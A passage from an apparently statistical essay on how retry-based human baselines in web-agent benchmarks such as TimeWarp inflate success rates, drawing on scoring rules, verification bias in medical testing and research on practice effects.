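The most important omission, apart from the rule for combining attempts, is the stage-one success rate, the only result from this study that would be directly comparable with the first-attempt rates for WebArena and OSWorld. If one success was enough for a goal to count, the stage-one rate was at most 97.1% and could have been much lower.

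A small side experiment suggests that first attempts at these goals often go wrong. To see how long it takes to record demonstrations by hand, Ishmam and Marino recorded 20 goals again on all six versions. They report an average of 1.3 retries per task, which means about three extra attempts for every ten tasks if the figure includes the first try, or thirteen if it does not. Someone recording a demonstration may start again after a stray click, so these retries are not the same as wrong answers in a test. Still, it would be odd if people who needed this many attempts to record demonstrations almost never needed a second one in the human baseline.

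The size of the retry set is also missing. Without it, readers can't tell how many of the 618 results come from an actual attempt. If the set had 80 goals, people would have tried more than four fifths of the tasks, and the equal rates would be much better evidence than with a set of 20.

Ishmam and Marino also do not state how many people took part. If there was only one participant, the 97.1% measures that person's ability to use these websites, much as the Windows AgentArena baseline measures one casual user's performance. If there were several, it is unclear whether each person retried only their own failures or every goal that anyone had failed, and whether a goal counted as solved when one person succeeded or only when most did.

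Ishmam and Marino also do not say who the participants were. In the checklist for authors at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they answer that their paper involves no research with human subjects. They may have taken this to mean studies that need ethical approval, or the participants may have been members of the team. Team members who had helped to write the goals would already have seen many of the answers. Because Ishmam and Marino answered "not applicable", they did not have to provide the participants' instructions or pay, which the checklist otherwise asks for.

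The time between the two stages and the order of the versions in stage two could also affect the results. Someone who retries a goal the same afternoon may remember where the answer was. If everyone worked through the versions from oldest to newest, they would have had the least practice on the encyclopedia with the search box at the bottom and the most on the modern sites. A random order would spread the effect of practice across the versions, but Ishmam and Marino do not mention using one.

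With a table of individual attempts, other researchers could answer most of these questions and calculate the human success rate under whichever rule they preferred. The released test file has columns for the site, the goal, the answer and a plan for reaching it, but none for the human attempts.

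## What do retries do to the reported success rate?

Suppose someone orders the wrong record player and then, on a second attempt, the right one. Their success rate for this goal is 0% if only the first attempt counts, 100% if only the last one counts, and 50% if the two are averaged. Ishmam and Marino report a human success rate of 97.1% across goals with one attempt and goals with several, so the meaning of that figure depends on how repeated attempts are counted.

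### Five scoring rules

Researchers can score several attempts at a goal by taking the first attempt, the last attempt or the average of all attempts. They can also count the goal as solved if at least one attempt succeeded, or only if every attempt did. Papers on AI agents usually call the share of goals solved at least once pass@k and the share solved every time pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, defines both alongside the average score and treats pass@k as an upper bound on performance and pass^k as a lower bound.

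All five rules give the same result for a single attempt. To see how far they move apart after that, suppose a person has the same chance *p* of success on every attempt, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others. The chance of failing all *k* attempts is then (1 − *p*)ᵏ. In every other case there is at least one success, so the chance of that is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of succeeding every time is *p*ᵏ. For a person who succeeds 80% of the time, the rules give these results:

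| Rule | Formula | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 6 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | *p* | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Last attempt | *p* | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Average of all attempts | *p* | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success | 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ | 80% | 96% | 99.99% |
| Success every time | *p*ᵏ | 80% | 64% | 26% |

After six attempts, the same person can have a score of 26% or practically 100%.

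Researchers don't know *p*, so they have to estimate these rates from the attempts they have. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives the usual method, which is to average over every possible selection of *k* attempts. For example, if three of five attempts at a goal succeed, there are ten ways to pick two attempts. Nine of these pairs contain at least one success and three contain two successes, so pass@2 is 90% and pass^2 is 30%.

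The attempts can also come from different people. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks in which the solver must work out a hidden rule from examples. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private evaluation puzzles of the original version. Every puzzle was solved by at least one of them, so the any-success rate was 100%.

For the next version, ARC-AGI-2, the organisers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, out of the two to ten who tried each one. This is good evidence that the puzzles are solvable, but a puzzle that eight out of ten people failed would have qualified. A two-person rule would still exclude some puzzles that a one-person rule would accept. For example, *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a puzzle based on Kepler's second law of planetary motion that one of six participants (17%) solved.

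ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with interactive games. *VISTA* (2026) reports that ten first-time players tried each game, and the organisers kept it only if at least two completed all levels. A game that each player had a 20% chance of completing would pass this test about 62% of the time.

### Retrying only the failures

Suppose a participant tries 100 goals, with an 80% chance of success on each attempt. They solve about 80. The researchers then ask for a second attempt at the 20 or so failures, and the participant solves about 16 of them. If a success on either attempt counts, the researchers report a success rate of about 96%, although the participant's chance on any one attempt is still 80%.

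This 96% is the any-success rate for two attempts. Repeating the 80 solved goals would not have changed it, because they already counted as solved. Retrying only the failures therefore measures the same rate with 120 attempts instead of 200. The 96% is misleading if readers take it for the share of attempts that succeed.

Some of the other scoring rules are misleading here too. These are the results they give for the same 120 attempts:

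| Rule | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 80 of 100 goals | 80% |
| Last attempt | 80 + 16 of 100 goals | 96% |
| At least one success | 80 + 16 of 100 goals | 96% |
| Success every time | 80 of 100 goals | 80% |
| Average for each goal, then across goals | 80 + (16 × ½) of 100 goals | 88% |
| All attempts pooled | 96 of 120 attempts | 80% |

If the participant had repeated every goal, the last-attempt rate would have been 80% and the share of goals solved on every attempt would have been 64%. The actual share solved on every attempt stays at 80% because the participant attempted most goals only once.

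Pooling all attempts gives the right answer in this example only because the goals are equally hard. If the participant always solved 80 of the goals and never solved the other 20, the first-attempt rate would still be 80%, but pooling would give 80 successes in 120 attempts, or 67%, because the hard goals would count twice.

### Why lucky successes escape a second look

If the participant repeated all 100 goals, they would solve about 16 of the 20 they had failed, but they would also fail about 16 of the 80 they had solved, so the total would stay at about 80. If they retried only the 20 failures, the score would include the new successes but not the new failures.

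The gains and losses balance for goals of any difficulty. If the chance of solving a goal is *p*, the chance of failing it and then solving it is (1 − *p*) × *p*, which equals the chance of solving it and then failing it, *p* × (1 − *p*).

Some successes on websites involve luck. Someone asked to order jeans with at least 60% cotton might pick a pair without checking the label and happen to be right. The checker passes the order, and if researchers have people retry only the tasks they failed, they never find out whether that person would check the label next time.

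Repeating an attempt doesn't bias the success rate if the reason for repeating it has nothing to do with the score. *Async-RBench* (2026), another benchmark for agents, allows a rerun when a documented technical fault made an attempt impossible to score, but never because the score was low. The rerun replaces the faulty attempt, and the researchers never pick the best of several valid ones. Repeating every task also avoids bias. In *BreakingWeb*, a browser benchmark from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), people attempted each task a second time whether or not they had already solved it.

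### Scoring each version separately

Retrying the failed goals on several versions of a website does not remove the bias. Suppose the participant tries each of the 100 goals on one version, then retries the 20 failures on all six versions and solves about 16 on each. If the researchers also count the other 80 goals as solved on every version, the success rate is again about 96% on each version.

If a success on any version counted for all of them, the rate would be almost 100%, because the chance of failing the same goal on all six versions would be 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 15,600.

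Counting the unretried goals as successes also makes the differences between versions look smaller. Suppose people have a 90% chance of success on a modern version, 60% on the oldest, and 80% on average across all six. Participants would then solve 18 of the 20 retried goals on the modern version and 12 on the oldest. With the 80 unretried goals added, the published rates would be 98% and 92%, so a real gap of 30 points would shrink to six.

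Under the same assumptions, an 83% chance of success per attempt would be enough to produce TimeWarp's published rate of 97.1%. This calculation does not show how likely Ishmam and Marino's participants were to succeed on each attempt, because they also retried some successes and the goals were certainly not equally hard.

### Goals that people always or never solve

The 16-point increase in the example assumes that the participant has the same chance of solving every goal. If the participant always solves 80 of the goals and never solves the other 20, the retries all fail and the reported rate stays at 80%. If the participant always solves 60 goals and has an even chance on each of the other 40, retries raise the rate, but by less than 16 points.

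| Goals | Solved at first | Failures solved on retry | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with an 80% chance | 80 | 16 of 20 | 96% |
| 60 always solved, 40 with a 50% chance | 80 | 10 of 20 | 90% |
| 80 always solved, 20 never solved | 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% |

One round of retries raises the success rate by the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all the goals, where *p* is the chance that a person solves a goal on any one attempt. The increase is zero for goals that people always or never solve and largest, at 25 percentage points, for goals they solve half the time. For a given first-attempt rate, the increase is largest when all goals are equally hard. A first-attempt rate of 80% can therefore rise by anything from 0 to 16 points. Readers can see the actual increase if the researchers publish the rates from before and after the retries.

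Real tasks tend to differ a great deal in difficulty. Bjarnason and colleagues ran several agents ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. One agent succeeded in 34.4% of its attempts. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts and 0.5% all five times. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, because it solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Allowing five attempts instead of one therefore raised its success rate by 18.5 points, much less than the simple formula predicts.

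### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they measure how well a screening test detects a disease. The definitive check, such as a biopsy, may be expensive or invasive, so they use it mostly on people who test positive. As a result, most of the cases that the screening test missed stay hidden. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) explains how this distorts the results, and *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* uses the more specific name "partial verification bias".

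In Alonzo's example, 100 of 1,000 people have a disease. The test is positive for 80 of them, so its sensitivity, the share of cases it detects, is 80%. It is also positive for 90 healthy people. Researchers check all 170 people with a positive result but only a tenth of the 830 with a negative one, and so find two of the 20 missed cases. Among the people they checked, the test detected 80 of 82 cases, so its sensitivity appears to be 98%.

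*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains a correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983. It uses the proportion with the disease among people who had the check to estimate how many of the others have it. Each checked person with a negative result represents ten people, so the two missed cases become 20 and the estimated sensitivity returns to 80%.

The correction can be large. Alonzo applies it to a study of 487 patients with chest pain, in which doctors had checked 62.5% of those with a positive heart scan and 6.9% of those with a negative one. The correction lowered the scan's estimated sensitivity from 74.1% to 24.0%.

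In a human baseline, the first attempt is like the screening test, because its result determines which goals are attempted again. The comparison is inexact because Alonzo's example leaves unchecked people out of the calculation, while a baseline that retries only failures includes the other goals and counts them as solved. Also, a biopsy nearly settles whether someone has the disease, but a second attempt at a goal involves as much luck as the first.

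The US Food and Drug Administration's statistical guidance on diagnostic tests contains a closer parallel. In its example, researchers compare a new test with an established but imperfect one, and the two agree for 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. The researchers then use a more reliable test on only the nine disagreements. The more reliable test's result matches the new test in eight of the nine, so they revise the total to 219 of 220, or 99.5%.

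The FDA calls this revision inappropriate. The apparent agreement can only rise, because nobody rechecks the cases where the tests agreed. In the example, both tests were wrong for seven of the 211 people on whom they agreed. Even tossing a coin instead of using the more reliable test would increase the apparent agreement. Likewise, if the researchers tossed a coin for each of the 20 failed goals instead of asking for a retry, about ten would become successes and the reported rate would rise from 80% to 90%.

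### Retesting a random sample of the successes

The FDA recommends rechecking at least some of the cases where the tests agreed, to get unbiased estimates. The equivalent for a human baseline is to retry some of the solved goals. Suppose the researchers draw 20 of the 80 solved goals at random, and the participant solves 16 of them again. Each of the 20 stands for four solved goals, so we would expect the participant to solve about 64 of the 80 again. Adding the 16 successes from the retried failures gives 80 out of 100.

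The estimate is 80% again, with 140 attempts instead of the 200 that two full rounds would take. Alonzo describes this kind of weighting for medical tests, where each person checked counts in inverse proportion to their chance of being selected, so someone with a one in four chance counts four times.

The sample estimates the success rate for a second attempt at every goal. Researchers who only want the first-attempt rate can publish the stage-one result. But they need the sample to estimate how often people repeat a success, because first attempts alone can't show this. Here, the sample suggests that the participant would solve 64 of the 100 goals both times.

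If participants retried the 20 failures and the 20 randomly sampled successes on all six versions, researchers could also estimate a separate success rate for each version, without assuming that a goal solved on one version is solved on all of them. The study would take 340 attempts, compared with 600 for six full passes.

A sample of 20 gives only a rough estimate, though, because each result moves the overall rate by four points. A participant with an 80% chance on every goal would solve between 13 and 19 of the 20 about 96% of the time, so the estimate could easily be anywhere from 68% to 92%, even before allowing for luck on the retried failures.

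Cronin and Vickers (2008) show how unstable such corrections can be in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. In their example, doctors screen 500 patients for cancer and take biopsies from 40 of the 400 with normal scans. If two of those 40 have cancer, the corrected sensitivity is 77%. If only one does, it is 87%. One patient changes the result by ten points because each of the 40 represents ten patients with normal scans.

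If people rarely fail a goal they have solved before, a human baseline that retests only a few successes can miss those failures. With only five retested successes, each would represent 16 goals. A participant with an 80% chance on each would solve all five again about a third of the time, and the researchers would conclude that successes always repeat. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly warns that when an agent succeeds on every attempt, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the true chance of success may be below 100%.

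### Retesting only the harder successes

Ishmam and Marino's participants retried the solved goals that the researchers considered more challenging, not a random sample. If one success is enough for a goal to count, failing a retry doesn't change the score. If the last attempt counts, these retries can reduce the bias, but how much depends on which goals the researchers choose.

The participant in the earlier example always solves 60 goals and has an even chance on the other 40. On the first attempt, they solve the 60 easy goals and 20 of the uncertain ones. They then solve ten of the 20 failures on a retry, for a total of 90. The researchers also choose 20 of the 80 solved goals for a retry.

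| Solved goals chosen for a retry | Solved before but failed on retry | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90% |
| 20 easy goals | 0 | 90% |
| 20 at random, without weighting | 2.5 on average | 87.5% |
| 20 at random, with weighting | 2.5 on average, each counting as four | 80% |
| The 20 uncertain goals | 10 | 80% |

The researchers remove all of the bias if they pick out exactly the uncertain goals, and none of it if they pick only easy ones. Their choice probably falls somewhere in between, so they remove an unknown part of the bias.

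Weighting the results afterwards cannot correct this. If the researchers treated the 20 uncertain goals as typical of all 80 successes, they would expect the participant to solve only 40 of the 80 again, and the estimate would drop to 50%. But nobody has retried the goals they considered easy, so how often people would fail those is unknown.

Researchers could get that information with a small addition to the protocol. Besides retesting every success on a goal they consider challenging, they could retest a random sample of the other successes and apply the weights only to that sample. Most retries would still go to the goals where they expect mistakes, but the result would no longer depend on whether they had correctly judged which goals are hard.

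### Realtime-Bench: five attempts at every task

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoided selective retries by having five people attempt every task. Its 30 web tasks and 20 games all keep changing while the person works. One web task is to win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600, and one game is to steer a moving snake until it has eaten five apples.

Tang and colleagues recruited 27 participants through the online research platform Prolific. Participants could read the instructions for as long as they liked before starting the clock. Five different people tried each task, for 250 attempts in total, so nobody's result could benefit from an earlier attempt at the same task.

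The human success rate was 7.3% on web tasks and 72.0% on games. These must be averages over attempts, because if Tang and colleagues had counted each web task as solved or unsolved, the web rate would have been a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 6.7% or 10%. Eleven successes in 150 attempts would give 7.3%, and 72 in 100 would give 72.0%.

The any-success rates would be higher. The 11 successes on web tasks could have come from anywhere from three to 11 tasks, so between 10% and 37% of the tasks had at least one success. For games, the range is 75% to 100%. The most successful agent on the web tasks, GPT-6 Astra with high reasoning effort, succeeded in 52.2% of its attempts. It would therefore still be ahead of people on web tasks even if people needed only one success in five attempts and the agent was scored on every attempt.

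At least 19 of the 30 web tasks had no human success, but this doesn't prove that people can't do them. If five people each had a 10% chance of solving a task, all five would fail 59% of the time. Tang and colleagues designed the tasks to be feasible for people, and they suggest that participants may have needed more time to understand unfamiliar rules. *Beyond Task Completion* checked feasibility more directly, by repeating each of its own tasks at least five times.

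The agents in Realtime-Bench attempted each task three times, so it is possible to calculate pass@2, the success rate if they had retried each failed task once. Across the 21 combinations of model and settings, pass@2 was 2.7 to 8 percentage points higher than pass@1. One retry would have raised GPT-6 Astra with high reasoning effort from 42.7% to 47.3%, compared with 67% if all tasks had been equally hard for it. The gain was small because the agent solved 36% of the tasks all three times and never solved 50%, so only 14% had mixed results. People may well gain more from a retry than these agents, because they can learn from the first attempt.

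The choice of scoring rule also affects which setting of GPT-6 Astra looks better. The model's average success rate is almost the same at high and low reasoning effort (42.7% and 42.0%). At low effort, it solved more tasks at least once in three attempts (54% against 50%), but at high effort it solved more tasks all three times (36% against 30%). The differences are only two and three tasks out of 50.

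## How much do people improve when they repeat a task?

People learn from their first attempt at a task, and psychologists call the resulting improvement a practice effect or retest effect. This effect was left out of the calculations about retries, which used the same chance of success for every attempt. Ishmam and Marino don't publish results by attempt, so the size of the effect in TimeWarp is unknown. In BreakingWeb, people attempted every task twice in a row, and the results of both attempts are public.

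### Two attempts at every task

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, by Yin, Guan and colleagues, presents BreakingWeb, a set of 519 tasks on working imitations of seven websites, including Gmail, Amazon and Reddit. Each task has one version on the normal site and another on a site that the researchers have disturbed, for example by adding near-identical decoy products, returning a server error, or showing a "Saved" message when the site has saved nothing. Both versions have the same instruction and correct outcome, and a competent user can work around every disturbance.

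The checker examines the final state of the site. If the instruction is to mark five unread invoice emails as read, someone who marks four of them fails, and so does someone who marks all five and an unrelated message.

People attempted 140 of the tasks, four for each combination of the seven websites and five difficulty levels. This makes sites and levels easy to compare, but the full benchmark is uneven, with 132 tasks at the middle level and 79 at the easiest. The success rates below therefore describe only the sample, and an estimate for the whole benchmark would need the weights that Yin and colleagues provide.

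Four research collaborators, paid as research assistants, did the tasks in the main study. Each attempted 70 of the 280 combinations of task and version, on sites they had not designed. The two versions of a task always went to different people, so nobody could use what they learned on the normal site to get past the disturbance.

Participants first made a "cold" attempt with only the instruction. The site then reset to the same starting state, and they immediately made a "warm" attempt at the same task, whether or not the first had succeeded. If someone closed a window between the two attempts, the recording tool marked the whole pair as not started, so a few "cold" attempts may have been the participant's second try at the task.

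| Version | Attempt | Tasks solved | Success rate | Median time | Median browser events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 107 of 140 | 76.4% | 75.7 seconds | 37 |
| Normal | Second | 113 of 140 | 80.7% | 32.3 seconds | 26.5 |
| Disturbed | First | 93 of 140 | 66.4% | 82.0 seconds | 47 |
| Disturbed | Second | 105 of 140 | 75.0% | 39.7 seconds | 32 |

The time people needed fell by more than half on both versions, while the number of browser events, such as clicks and keystrokes, fell by only about 30%. Most of the time saved probably came from having less to read and work out.

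It is unclear whether participants knew the result of their first attempt before they began the second. They ended each attempt by pressing an "Evaluate" button, but the description of the recording tool omits what appeared next. They must have seen some results eventually, because a feedback form after the second attempt let them report that the checker had marked an apparent success as a failure. Correctness feedback may therefore account for some of the improvement.

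### Practice without selection

BreakingWeb's participants repeated the tasks they had passed as well as those they had failed, so gains and losses due to luck should roughly cancel out. The rise in their total scores is therefore a fair measure of how much practice helped, minus whatever they lost through boredom or haste.

Suppose that on the normal sites, 12 of the 33 first-attempt failures became successes and six of the 107 successes became failures, giving the published total of 113. If participants had retried only their failures, the researchers would have counted the 12 gains but missed the six losses, and would have reported 119 of 140, or 85.0%. That would be an increase of 8.6 points, twice the actual improvement.

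The numbers of gains and losses are not public, so it is hard to judge the role of chance. If there were 12 gains and six losses, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The improvement on the normal sites is therefore weak evidence of learning by itself, but the combined improvement on both versions, 18 tasks out of 280, is harder to attribute to chance.

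The disturbances also seemed to matter less after practice. On first attempts, people solved 14 fewer tasks on the disturbed sites than on the normal ones, a drop of 10.0 percentage points. On second attempts they solved eight fewer, a drop of 5.7 points. Yin and colleagues suggest that people improve most clearly at recovering from problems. That is plausible, but people also had more first-attempt failures to correct on the disturbed sites (47, against 33 on the normal ones), and the two drops differ by only six tasks.

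Completion times followed a different pattern. A disturbance added 8% to the median time on a first attempt and 23% on a second, because practised people spent less time on the rest of the task. Whether practice shrinks the difference between two versions of a task can therefore depend on whether researchers measure success rates or completion times.

### Who improved, and at what?

The success rates for each participant fit 35 tasks on each version, which makes it possible to recover the counts.

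| Participant | Solved on first attempt | Solved on second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 55 of 70 | 55 of 70 | 0 |
| A2 | 55 of 70 | 54 of 70 | −1 |
| A3 | 48 of 70 | 56 of 70 | +8 |
| A4 | 42 of 70 | 53 of 70 | +11 |

The whole improvement came from the two people who had done worst at first. The other two, A1 and A2, together showed no practice effect. After one repetition, all four people's scores were within three tasks of one another. Some of this may be luck, since A4's first attempts could have gone unusually badly and each person had a different set of tasks. Still, the choice of participants seems to have affected the first-attempt rate much more than the second-attempt rate.

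People with similar overall success rates did not always solve the same tasks. Four other annotators repeated 35 of the combinations of task and version, and their outcomes matched the original participant's in 68.6% of cases, compared with about 66% expected by chance if two people each succeed 78% of the time. The typical new annotator also produced 1.58 times as many browser events as the original participant.

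The kind of disturbance made a difference too. These counts come from the published percentages for the disturbed sites:

| What the disturbance required | Tasks | Solved first | Solved second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the right item among decoys or misleading content | 45 | 30 | 31 |
| Keeping track of which steps were done | 22 | 11 | 15 |
| Leaving a blocked route and trying another | 22 | 19 | 22 |
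| Checking that a change had taken effect | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| Planning the steps or revising the plan | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Finding another way when the obvious one was missing | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Waiting or retrying when the site was slow or unreliable | 7 | 5 | 5 |

On the second attempt, people solved every task with a blocked route. On tasks with decoys, they failed 15 the first time and 14 the second. This may be because a blocked route is obvious, whereas someone who has ordered a decoy may think the order was correct and buy it again. Most of these groups of tasks are far too small to prove this, and the totals don't show whether people failed any tasks on the second attempt that they had solved on the first.

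### What survives a change of version?

BreakingWeb's participants made their second attempts on exactly the same site as their first. In TimeWarp's second stage, most retries are on a version of the site that the participant has not yet used for that goal, so some of what they learned will no longer help.

| What the person learned | Example from TimeWarp | Use on another version |
|---|---|---|
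| What the instruction means | "Order jeans with at least 60% cotton" requires a look at the product details | All of it |
| The answer | The difference in population between Hong Kong and Macau | All of it |
| How the site works | The encyclopedia's search needs nearly exact titles, and the box is at the bottom of the page | The first part mostly, the second only if the layout is similar |
| A way round an obstacle | How to close a pop-up advertisement in the 2025 shop | Only where the same obstacle appears |

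The answer is the most troublesome of these, because Ishmam and Marino keep it the same on all six versions. Someone who has worked out the population difference once can report it again without finding either article. Even in the shop, the confirmation code for the right record player is the same on every version, so a participant who wrote it down could report it without buying anything. More likely, they would remember the product's name and go straight to it, skipping most of the search.

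BreakingWeb's checker passes a task only if the participant has changed the site. A participant who remembers which product was the best value saves time but still has to order it again. Remembering the answer is therefore a bigger advantage in TimeWarp, at least when the goal is to find information.

A wrong answer carries over just as easily. Someone who thinks a question about Macau concerns the whole of China may fail all six versions, because changing the search box does not fix the misunderstanding.

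*Brief International Cognitive Assessment for MS (BICAMS)*, a set of standards for a short test battery used in multiple sclerosis, makes a related distinction for patients who are retested. It separates item-specific learning, such as remembering the words on a list, from task-specific learning, such as finding a good way to memorise figures. Changing the words or figures removes item-specific learning but not task-specific learning.

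Each new version of a TimeWarp site changes the procedure for a task but keeps the goal the same. To remove item-specific learning, researchers would have to do almost the opposite and keep the site but change the goal, for instance by asking for the population difference between two other places.

### What happens when people retake ability tests?

Psychologists have measured practice effects on tests of reasoning, memory and other abilities for decades. They usually express the gain in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) combined 50 studies with 134,436 participants and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size moves the average person to about the 60th percentile of first-time test takers.

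People improve more when they retake an identical test than when they take an alternate form, which has different but equivalent questions. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, give average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations for identical forms and 0.22 to 0.23 for alternate forms, so more than half of the gain remains when the questions change. If the new questions differ only on the surface, people often improve almost as much as on an identical test.

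Across TimeWarp's six versions, the encyclopedia has the same questions and answers but a different route between them, whereas an alternate form of a test has new answers. The larger gains measured on identical tests are therefore the better guide for goals where the difficulty lies in understanding the question or finding the fact. The smaller gains on alternate forms are a closer match when the difficulty is mostly in using the site.

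Gains on ability tests do not translate directly into success rates on websites. A reasoning test has many short questions and scores people relative to others, while success on a web task may depend on a single button. The comparison is more useful for identifying the conditions that make practice effects larger or smaller.

Improvement depends partly on the number of repetitions. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) analysed 122 studies with 153,185 people and found no further score gains after the third test. *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests* (Scharfen, Jansen and Holling, 2018) analysed 68 studies separately and found that scores kept rising until the fourth test. If web tasks are similar, most of the improvement would come in the first three or four attempts, and a TimeWarp participant who attempts a goal seven times would perform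 near their best in about half of those attempts.

People's speed keeps improving over more repetitions than their success rate does. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* (Scharfen, Blum and Holling, 2018) found that response times fell by 0.24 standard deviations on the second test, 0.37 on the third and 0.50 on the fourth, with no sign of levelling off. The reductions were larger on complex tasks than on simple ones. These results fit those of BreakingWeb, where practice had a much clearer effect on time than on success. Comparing completion times between versions is therefore risky even when success rates have stopped rising.

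*Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Pallentin, Rummel and Danner, 2026) tested 203 people three times and found that they gained about two thirds of a standard deviation, or roughly ten IQ points, with each retest. Gains varied by type of task, with memory tasks showing the largest and creative tasks the smallest. People did not differ significantly in how fast they improved. BreakingWeb's participants did differ, but there were only four of them, too few to compare with 203.

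Some studies of retesting also have the selection problem. *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting* (Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr, 2002) found that 4,726 candidates for police jobs improved on both their second and third attempts at identical tests. But people often retake a hiring or licensing test because they did badly, so part of their improvement may be luck.

People repeat some mistakes even when they retake an identical test. *Does Retest Effect Impact Test Performance of Repeaters in Different Subgroups?*, a study from the testing organisation ETS, found that people who retook the same form of a professional exam were wrong both times in more than a third of their responses. Repetition helps people with questions they nearly solved, but it doesn't teach them what they don't know.

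### Six retries in a row

Practice can create or hide a difference between versions, depending on the order in which people use them. In an invented example with no earlier stage, suppose people who are new to a goal succeed 70% of the time on the oldest version and 80% on each of the other five. Practice adds six percentage points on the second attempt and ten on every later attempt, both relative to the first.

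| Order | Oldest version | Average of the other five | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | 70.0% | 89.2% | 19.2 points |
| Oldest last | 80.0% | 87.2% | 7.2 points |
| Every version equally often in every position | 77.7% | 87.7% | 10.0 points |

The true gap is ten points. Someone who starts with the oldest version uses it without any practice, so the gap looks almost twice as large.

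A *Latin square* is a simple way to balance the order. It is a grid in which every version appears once in each row and once in each column. With six versions, six orders are enough:

| Order | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
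| F | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

In this particular square, each version also directly follows every other version exactly once. This matters because some versions prepare people for the next one better than others do. Someone who has just used the table of contents in one version of the encyclopedia will probably look for one in the next.

Researchers can use the square with one participant instead of six. That person follows order A for the first goal, order B for the second, and so on, although all the results would still depend on their abilities.

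Balancing spreads practice evenly over the versions but does not remove it, so all the success rates in the example are 7.7 points higher than they would be for newcomers. Balancing recovers the true gap in the example only because practice helps equally on every version. But in BreakingWeb, practice added 12 successes on the disturbed sites and six on the normal ones. If the older TimeWarp versions also gain more from practice, even a perfectly balanced second stage would understate how much harder they are at first.

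People could therefore do equally well on all six versions after several attempts and still find the oldest one harder on their first attempt. Results from first attempts would be better evidence for Ishmam and Marino's claim that no version makes the goals harder.

A long break between versions might reduce practice effects only slightly. Sommer and Arendasy report that these effects shrink with time but can still be noticeable after several years. In the speed tests, waiting a year reduced the gain by only about 0.05 standard deviations. People who forget a population figure within a week may still remember that the encyclopedia needs an exact title.

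### Different people for each version

Letting each person try each goal only once is the surest way to stop them from carrying an answer from one version to another. ARC-AGI-3, for example, uses players who have never seen the game. In BreakingWeb, no participant tried the same goal on both the normal and the disturbed site. Each participant also did about as many tasks on normal sites as on disturbed ones, so a strong participant could not make one version look easy overall.

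The same design would work for TimeWarp. Researchers could recruit six people and divide the test goals, of which there are probably 103, into six groups of about 17. The first person would try group A on version 1, group B on version 2, and so on. The second would try group A on version 2, group B on version 3, and so on. Together, the six people would try every goal on every version, and nobody would see the same goal twice.

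This design takes 618 attempts, the same number as six full passes by one person. At the WebArena average of 110 seconds per attempt, each participant would need a little over three hours. Every result would be a first attempt at the goal, although participants would still get to know the sites as they worked. Presenting the goals in a random order would keep that familiarity from favouring any one version.

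The drawback is that differences between people add noise. On normal sites, BreakingWeb's participants had first-attempt success rates ranging from 60% to 89%. In the six-person design, everyone contributes equally to each version, so these differences largely cancel in the overall rates. But for a single goal, a failure on the 2001 encyclopedia might be due to the version or to the person who attempted it. With 103 attempts per version and a success rate of about 90%, two equally hard versions would often differ by four percentage points by chance. A ten-point gap would be fairly clear, but detecting a three-point gap would take many more people.

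### Results by attempt number

Researchers who want people to repeat tasks can publish a separate success rate for each attempt, as Yin and colleagues do. Readers can then use the rate for either newcomers or practised people, and see whether performance has levelled off. If success stops rising after the third attempt, differences between versions on later attempts are unlikely to come from practice.

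For TimeWarp, such a table would have to separate the goals that people failed in stage one from those they solved. The failed goals have a first-attempt success rate of 0% by definition, so a rise on the second attempt would reflect luck as well as learning. The solved goals that people repeated start at 100%, so their success rate can only fall. Comparisons from the second attempt onwards are safer because the goals weren't chosen based on those results.

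Ishmam and Marino's protocol would allow a direct test of what people carry over from one version to another. One of the six retries of each goal is on the version that the participant used in stage one, so if the order is random, that version comes first about one time in six. If people succeeded more often on these first retries than on first retries with other versions, that would show they had learned something about the familiar version. Equal success would suggest that they had mainly carried over the meaning of the instruction and the answer. With 20 retried goals, each participant would provide only three or four first retries on a familiar version, so the comparison would need results from many people.

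## What changes when participants are not told whether they were right?

When people retry a goal, whether they repeat what they did the first time or try something else depends mostly on whether they think the first attempt succeeded. Ishmam and Marino do not tell their participants whether it did, so someone who buys the wrong record player may buy it again in all six versions of the shop.

Researchers could instead tell participants whether they were right, or give them the correct answer as well. Suppose a participant has failed two TimeWarp goals. What they can do on a retry depends on what they have heard:

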